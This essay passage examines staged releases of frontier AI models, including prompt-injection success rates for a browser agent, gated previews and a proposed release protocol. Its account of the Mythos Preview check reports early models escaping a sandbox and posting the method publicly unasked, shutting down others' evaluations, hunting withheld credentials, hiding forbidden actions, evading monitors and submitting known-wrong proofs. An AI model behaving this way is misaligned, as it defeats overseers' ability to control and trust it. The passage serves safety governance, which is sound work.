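Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets Anthropic's model click, type and fill in forms, is the closest real counterpart to the invented agent. Anthropic opened it to 1,000 paying customers in August 2025. *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, the announcement, gave results from 123 test cases in which a web page or email contained instructions meant to hijack the agent. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% of the time with them. On a separate set of four browser-specific attacks,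 the safeguards cut the success rate from 35.7% to zero. Anthropic wanted to bring attack success rates much closer to zero before releasing the extension more widely.

Publishing the rates gave outsiders a baseline, which few releases provide. But "much closer to zero" could mean 5% or 0.1%, a fiftyfold difference that matters to someone whose email could be exposed. The rates also come from staged attacks, so they don't show how often anyone attacked the 1,000 customers.

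Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the company therefore offered it only to organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity. Axios reported that wider access to such models would depend on whether the company could build sufficient safeguards.

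In June Anthropic decided that it had built sufficient safeguards and released Fable 5 to the public. Fable passes certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic could learn little about this arrangement from the partners' preview, so it relied on its own evaluations and on attacks by internal and external testers. It could have made "sufficient" measurable by setting one limit on the share of dangerous requests that reach the stronger model and another on the share of harmless requests that go to the weaker one. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Axios that the launch settings were "deliberately more conservative" and that fewer harmless requests would be diverted over time.

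OpenAI came closer to stating a question for its limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol to answer. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that the preview would test whether the safeguards constrain misuse and whether legitimate users can still do normal work. Before the preview, OpenAI had spent over 700,000 hours of computing time on high-end chips searching for universal jailbreaks. It planned to open the model to everyone "in the coming weeks". The announcement gives no rate of misuse or wrongly blocked work that would have delayed the general release.

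With a later model, Astra, OpenAI staged the release of a capability as well as access to the model. It planned to let a group of testers use the model for advanced cybersecurity work first, and then to extend this use through a programme for defenders, while other users got the rest of the model's capabilities (OpenAI). This follows the logic of increasing capability separately from the number of users.

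Google also gave defenders access first. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model on 30 September as "rolling out soon", and AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the public would have to wait. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* gives early access to defenders such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies. *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that paying developers and Google AI Ultra subscribers would be next, but that Google had confirmed no date for a general launch. Two weeks after the announcement, Google published an account of its safety work, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers misuse, jailbreak resistance, loss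 of control and external testing.

The next table compares the five releases. "In advance" means that the company had published the item by the day the stage began or, for Fable 5, by the time Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview. "Not found" means only that the public sources used for the table don't include the item. The company may have settled it privately or published it elsewhere. This is especially likely for Argon, whose entries are based on announcements, news coverage and the safety report's table of contents.

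| | Claude for Chrome | Mythos Preview | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol preview | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | In advance: attacks will succeed far less often | Not found | In advance: the safeguards are sufficient | In advance: safeguards limit misuse but allow normal work | Not found |
| Outcome | In advance: share of test attacks that succeed | Not found | Later: universal jailbreaks found by testers | In advance, but loosely: misuse and blocked work | Not found |
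| Threshold | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Duration | Not found | Not found | Not found | In advance: "coming weeks" | Not found |
| Stopping rule | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Decision-maker | Not found | Not found | Not found | In advance: OpenAI, in talks with the US government | Not found |
| Result from live use | Not found | Later: incidents during internal use | Later: a bypass of the safeguards | Not found | Not found |

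The rows for thresholds and stopping rules matter most, because a company that sets neither can call almost any result a success, as OpenAI could with GPT-2's credibility scores. The labs kept early exposure small and tested their safeguards hard, so these releases were more than marketing exercises. But outsiders can't tell from the public record whether any of the five models passed.

### The 24-hour check before internal use

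Anthropic's most experiment-like gate came before any partner had access to Mythos Preview. The company had previously let staff use a new model as soon as evaluations during training looked acceptable. Mythos Preview was so capable that Anthropic feared it might damage the company's own systems. For 24 hours, Anthropic therefore limited the first deployable version to a small group of testers and kept it out of internal tools that let the model act as an agent.

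Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) ran about a dozen assessments in parallel. Anthropic lists several of them:

- An automated audit put the model in many invented situations. In a second version of the audit, researchers altered the model's internal activity to suppress its awareness of being tested.
- The model answered a week of real requests that staff had made to coding agents, while a monitor checked its behaviour.
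- Researchers tested whether it could evade safeguards, whether it deliberately did badly on tests of dangerous abilities, and how much it could work out without writing down its reasoning.
- Security specialists tried to get it to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys.

The team combined the findings into one recommendation, and research leaders reviewed it before they lifted the block.

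The assessment found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. The model refused to steal weights or keys even under pressure, and in one case it told the user about a malicious instruction instead of following it. But it was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks without alerting a monitor. It also sometimes invented steps it had not carried out, or knowingly submitted incorrect proofs. The team recommended going ahead, and internal use began on 24 February.

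The worst behaviour appeared only afterwards. In one test of an early version, a simulated user asked the model to escape from a closed-off computer and send a message to a researcher. It did so, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. Another early version was told to end one evaluation but also shut down everyone else's similar evaluations. Others searched for passwords and keys that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. It attributes them to reckless attempts to finish a task, not to a hidden goal.

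Anthropic was unusually candid about why the check missed these problems. The automated auditor was poor at imitating very long sessions, where the most worrying behaviour occurred. Many of the worst actions were rare, so finding them would have taken a large number of transcripts. The short deadline encouraged the team to look for blatant failures. The small group of testers could not reproduce the variety of tasks the whole staff would bring.

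A one-day check would have failed simply because the behaviour was so rare. Early versions took forbidden actions and then tried to hide them in fewer than 1 in 100,000 interactions. Even at a rate of 1 in 100,000, the team would need about 300,000 interactions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Evaluation awareness makes detection harder still. In about 29% of transcripts from the company's main behavioural tests, internal measurements suggested that the model privately considered whether it was being tested.

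A longer check would help, but changing the model's permissions would help more. Anthropic's gate was all or nothing, so it had to choose between a small test group and a realistic range of tasks. It could let many staff use the model in agentic tools without internet access or stored passwords, then grant each of these once the logs met a stated limit. That would provide long sessions and varied tasks while keeping the possible damage small.

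The check had a fixed length, a named group of decision-makers and the power to delay, and Anthropic published the check's weaknesses. The system card does not specify what result would have kept the block in place. Anthropic also changed how it trained the model several times before the April release. The browser-agent company's rules would require each new set of weights to pass the check again.

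### What Anthropic decided in November

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay announcing one new delay and describing several other restrictions. A passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) shows that the six-week delay applies to pretraining, the long first phase of training. News headlines reported that Anthropic had paused the release of its next model, but the pause on general releases is a separate decision. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei on both releases and internal use.

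| Decision | What would end it | Is the condition measurable? |
|---|---|---|
| Pause general release of new frontier models | Better misuse classifiers | Not as published: Amodei refers to a "standard" but gives no figure |
| Limit internal use of one frontier model | More testing, and stronger monitoring and controls | Not as published |
| Delay pretraining of the next model from November to January | Satisfactory progress on safety and security | The earliest date is, but "satisfactory" is not |
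| Wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research | The end of the 14 days | Yes, but it measures only time |

The classifier pause has the most useful condition because it links a stage to a safeguard that Anthropic can test. The company could publish the share of attacks that the classifiers must stop, the effort that testers must spend attacking them, and the highest acceptable share of wrongly blocked requests. These figures would reveal little to an attacker because they don't show how to get past a classifier.

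The 14-day wait is an experiment in the everyday sense that Anthropic is trying it out. It delays using a model to build its successors, so staff have time to find faults. But if the wait ends on day 15 whatever they find, it only postpones that use. Anthropic could make the decision depend on the findings by listing the checks to complete in those 14 days and the results that would extend the wait. It would also need to define what counts as a new frontier model, since a company that improved its model in many small steps might never trigger the wait.

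Amodei suggests that a law should set a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, and let a government agency extend it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that if companies applied such a wait to every improvement, the longer version would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the 14-day version by about two weeks. These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty. They suggest that a wait delays full automation by roughly its own length, so its value for safety depends on what people do with that time.

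### What safety frameworks say about halting

Each of the three labs has a written framework for severe risks that relates a model's abilities to the safeguards it needs. When Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, it said the policy would require a temporary pause in training if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures. The third version of the policy, which applied to Mythos Preview, emphasises disclosure. If Anthropic releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in its last risk report, it must publish a discussion of how the model changes the analysis. Anthropic says in the system card that the policy did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview from the public, so its most consequential decision not to release a model that spring came from outside its framework.

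OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 explicitly requires OpenAI to halt development if a model reaches the "Critical" level, until it has specified adequate safeguards. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI tested Sol against the cyber threshold on the browsers Chromium and Firefox. The model found flaws and some building blocks for an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself, so OpenAI concluded that it was below "Critical". A complete working attack is close to a predeclared outcome, because two people watching the test would probably agree on whether the attack worked. OpenAI acknowledges that such tests can't capture every way people may combine a model with other tools.

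The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework allow general release of a model that has reached a critical capability level only after a governance body has judged the safety case adequate. This makes a specific body responsible for the decision, but "adequate" allows almost as much discretion as OpenAI's "sufficiently minimized".

These conditions all concern what a model could do and whether the safeguards look strong enough before release, while the browser-agent company's stopping rules depend on harm that has happened in use. The two approaches complement each other because harm counts come too late to prevent a disaster and capability tests miss many ordinary failures. Harm counts would fit into documents the labs already have. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers detecting, investigating and reporting critical safety incidents. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk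 Update* (2026), the risk assessment for Mythos Preview, has a section on observations that could change its conclusions. A numerical limit on harm in either document would turn a general promise to respond into a rule that outsiders could check.

### Writing the protocol and holding the system still

The easiest change is to write and date a protocol before each stage. Most of the work is defining the harm and testing the grader on old sessions, which a careful company would do anyway. Product managers are likely to resist because a number they chose in March may block a launch they want in May. Some safety staff may also object, since a fixed list of outcomes could make it harder to act on unexpected problems. The company can address both objections by allowing amendments with a date and a reason, and by treating unexpected findings as grounds to pause a release but never to approve one.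 OpenAI showed with its GPT-5.4 forecasts that a lab can register a plan and amend it openly around a real launch.

Freezing the system is harder. In the Sol preview, OpenAI intended to use feedback to reduce unnecessary blocks and improve how the safeguards interpret context, and to repair newly discovered jailbreaks quickly. These are sensible aims, but if the safeguards change every few days, a rate of misuse or blocked work measured across the whole preview doesn't describe the version that goes to the public. Engineers would reasonably object to leaving a known fault in place to keep the data clean.

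A lab could instead divide a preview into two-week blocks and, like the browser-agent company, make all changes except urgent repairs between blocks. A six-week preview would then give up to three clean measurements, the last of them on the system the lab wants to release. The drawback is that some users would have to put up with an annoying safeguard for up to two weeks longer.

When a lab improves its grader, it should also keep the old one and run both on the same sessions, so that it doesn't mistake the effect of the new grader for a change in the harm rate. This takes some computing time but should meet little resistance.

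### Keeping a control group and counting the harm

A control group requires the company to keep the old version running. Infrastructure teams will object because the old model occupies expensive chips, and sales teams will object because customers want the new one. If the new version is safer, users kept on the old one also suffer some avoidable harm, though usually not much. Suppose the browser agent handles a million sessions a month and the new version cuts harm events from 5 to 3 per 10,000 sessions. Keeping 5% of sessions on the old version for another month causes 10 extra harm events, and the company can refund the affected customers. Comparing the two groups lets the company tell whether a later rise in complaints comes from the new version or from the Christmas season.

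Labs can use controls in partner previews too. A partner could randomly send half its suitable tasks to the earlier model and half to the new one, then report errors on both. This works for failures in ordinary work, but not for misuse.

Counting harm takes logs, graders and human readers, but less human labour than it first appears. If the company compares 156,000 sessions and the grader flags 20 in every 10,000, people have to read 312 sessions. At 15 minutes each, that takes 78 hours. They also need time to read unflagged sessions and test cases added to check the grader.

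Privacy is the bigger obstacle. A browser agent's log can contain addresses, medical appointments and bank details, and business customers may refuse to let anyone at an AI company read their sessions. The company should do more than reassure them. It should get consent, remove identifying details and delete the logs when the period for refunds and claims is over. For customers who still refuse, the software could count harm events on the customer's own systems and send back only totals. OpenAI says it is working with businesses on privacy-preserving detection and on safety controls that customers operate themselves, which could support such counts. Outsiders would be less able to check these counts, so the company should report them separately.

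### Giving a board the last word

Research leaders at Anthropic, whose own teams stood to use the model, reviewed the result of the 24-hour check. They may have judged it fairly, but nobody outside the company could have overruled them. Embedded assessors can now report on such a decision but cannot block it. The next step is to give an independent board access to the logs and a vote on each gate.

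Each stage would add a few fees and some days of work, but the larger burden would be the delay while the board reads the evidence. The board would be enforcing a limit that the company had chosen, but executives and investors will still object that outsiders could hold up a valuable product without losing any money themselves. Executives who think the limit is too strict can argue for a looser one before the stage begins, when they don't know whether they will need it.

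Like a government approver, the board should have a deadline, such as five working days after it receives complete data.

### A registry for AI releases

Drug companies in the United States must register most of their trials in ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database. An "AI ClinicalTrials.gov" would hold a dated protocol for each release stage, along with every amendment and the result. Each entry would answer the seven questions in the table of releases. Anyone checking whether Fable 5 had met its condition could then look up the condition.

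A registry lets outsiders see which results are missing. If a company registers ten gates and reports on eight, anyone can ask about the other two. Without a registry, companies can leave failed stages unreported, and the public record will contain mostly successes.

The medical registry also shows that a database alone is not enough. Investigators had little reason to register until 2005, when leading medical journals began refusing to publish trials that were not registered at the start. A 2007 US law required many trials to report their results within a year of completion. In 2020 DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre examined more than 4,200 trials that were due to report under this law and found that 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all. Regulators could fine those who missed the deadline but had not done so. AI developers don't depend on journals, so the pressure would have to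 come from elsewhere. Governments and large companies could refuse to buy models with no registered protocol, and insurers could charge more to cover such models.

Registration takes a few hours, so the resistance would be about secrecy. A protocol can reveal an unannounced feature, a launch date or a weakness that attackers could exploit. A company can address most of these concerns by depositing the protocol under seal and publishing it when the stage ends. The Open Science Framework, which OpenAI used for its forecasts, already lets researchers delay publication. A company that doesn't trust any registry can instead publish a cryptographic hash of the protocol, a short string of characters that would change if the document were altered. When the company later releases the protocol, anyone can check it against the hash.

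Some details should stay secret for longer, such as the exact attacks that still work. In the public version of its risk assessment, Anthropic removed text that could help people misuse the model or that would reveal valuable business information. Its internal stress-testing team can read the full text, and some outside reviewers will also be able to. To check that it doesn't hide too much, Anthropic asks all of them whether the redactions are justified. A registry could require the same review and publish the reviewers' answers.

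### Publishing failed gates

Companies are most reluctant to publish failures, the entries outsiders need most, because a failed gate can bring bad headlines, worried customers and lawsuits. Communications staff will point out that rivals who run no tests have no failures to report.

Anthropic's documents on Mythos Preview are evidence that a lab can survive this kind of disclosure. The company disclosed the incidents, the weaknesses of its 24-hour check and errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It wrote that this standard of rigour "would be insufficient for more capable future models". It still attracted partners and floated on the stock market seven months later. But Anthropic chose what to publish, and did so when it also had an impressive model to show. A rule requiring disclosure at every gate would be more informative because it would also cover embarrassing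 results that a company has no good occasion to mention.

The legal objection is more serious. A protocol for the browser agent states that the company will tolerate up to 10 unrequested actions per 10,000 sessions. If one of those actions empties a user's savings account, the user's lawyer can use that line as evidence against the company. In-house lawyers may therefore prefer vague wording, such as a promise to keep risks low.

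That advice protects the company less than it seems to. Logs, emails and test results may come out in a lawsuit anyway, and a company that never set a limit will have to explain why it didn't. If the company set a protocol and followed it, the protocol is evidence that it took care. The legal risk is real for any company that expects to override its own rules, because a protocol it ignored is evidence against it.

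A law could reduce this risk without excusing the harm. US federal courts generally don't let a plaintiff use later repairs to prove negligence, because otherwise companies might avoid making them. Legislators could give similar protection to a published failed gate, so that publishing it would not count as an admission of fault. The injured customer could still sue over the lost money. This would fit Amodei's view, quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that companies should pay for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care, and that merely complying with AI legislation should not protect them.

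### Competition

All these changes take time, and labs compete on speed. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The browser agent's third stage alone takes six weeks, so a lab that releases a new model every two or three months might spend half of each cycle waiting for results.

OpenAI makes a related objection to the limited access that the US government requested for Sol. It argues that such a process keeps the best tools from users, businesses and defenders, and should not become the long-term default. A company should weigh this drawback, but it is a reason to run short tests with clear endings. A preview that ends when the data meet a predeclared threshold can be shorter than one that lasts until somebody feels comfortable.

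Caution may also set labs back less than they fear. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially as the essay contained other news. Using a model, Lifland estimates that the six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues. Lifland, who wants a much longer slowdown, sees this as a weakness, but the estimate also suggests that a lab could delay one step of its work without falling six weeks behind.

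*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how one company's good practice can spread. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Amodei reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few such conversations. Mowshowitz suspects that some recruits name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear, but agrees that the effects are usually good. This depends on applicants being able to tell a serious practice from an imitation, which would be easier with a public protocol than with a promise to release models carefully.

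Labs will probably adopt dated protocols, keep better logs and report some failures without being required to. They are less likely to create boards that can block a profitable launch, since the first company to do so would bear the whole cost. For models that could cause severe harm to outsiders, a law that binds all competitors is more realistic.

### A protocol for the browser agent

The protocol below brings together the invented company's decisions. Stage 3 needs about 78,000 sessions per group. This is a base of 51,000, raised to 74,000 to allow for 10 sessions per user, plus up to 5% for planned interim looks. The company would recalculate the figure before the stage if organisations made up much of the sample, because their sessions are less independent. For stage 4 it has chosen the shortest plan, which allows no irreversible losses. Under this plan, an agent whose true loss rate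 was a tenth of the limit would still fail the stage about a quarter of the time. All the figures are invented, and the size of stage 2, the 30-day wait for refunds and the deadline for publication appear here for the first time.

| Item | What the company commits to |
|---|---|
| Registration | Deposit the protocol, grading prompt and analysis plan before stage 1, under seal if necessary. Date and explain every amendment |
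| Version | Freeze the agent during each stage. New weights, tools or permissions return it to stage 1. New instructions or safeguards require a replay and restart the stage's count |
| Hypothesis A, the primary outcome | Unrequested consequential actions rise by less than 5 per 10,000 sessions over the old agent's rate, and stay below 10 per 10,000 |
| Hypothesis B | Irreversible losses stay below 1 per 100,000 sessions. A loss counts if nobody can reverse it within 30 days, or sooner if recovery is clearly impossible |
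| Hypothesis C | In 2,000 paid hours, testers find no reusable way to make the agent send money to an attacker. The safeguards wrongly block fewer than 1% of ordinary sessions |
| Before live use | Replay old sessions with the old agent to check the simulation, then with the new one. A forecast above 10 harm events per 10,000 sessions stops the release |
| Stage 1: staff | 5,000 sessions, starting with one person. Pass: no irreversible loss, and a tested fix for every unrequested action |
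| Stage 2: invited customers | 10,000 sessions. Pass: no irreversible loss, and no evidence that refutes Hypothesis A |
| Stage 3: random share of consenting users | 78,000 sessions in each group over at least six weeks, with five planned looks. Pass: upper bounds below both limits in Hypothesis A, no continuing rise as users gain experience, and Hypothesis C met |
| Stage 4: everyone | Stay at the first share until 300,000 sessions, each at least 30 days old, contain no irreversible loss. Then widen access. Add permissions only after this |
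| Control groups | Keep 5% of users on the old agent for over a month after the main test, and a smaller group for a year to study dependence and loss of skill |
| Automatic pause | One suspected irreversible loss; harm events reaching 4.17 + 0.000721 × sessions (12 events at 10,000 sessions); four harm events in a block of 1,000 sessions; or more than one missing log per 5,000 sessions |
| Testers' warnings | If two testers independently report a concern, add no users until somebody outside the product team has answered in writing |
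| Limits on damage | No more than $200 per session without approval on a second device, a ten-minute hold on large payments, and prompt refunds |
| Board | Five members, three of them outsiders. Two can order a pause. A majority can order a rollback or open a stage, but can't approve an agent that failed a test. Permission to continue past a stop expires after 5,000 sessions |
| After release | Check 2,000 random sessions a day. Add 1 point per harm event, subtract 0.000721 per session, never go below zero, and pause at 10 points |
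| Publication | Publish the result of every gate, passed or failed, within 30 days of the decision |
| Not tested | Fraud by the agent's own users, effects that take more than a year, and harms that nobody has thought to count |
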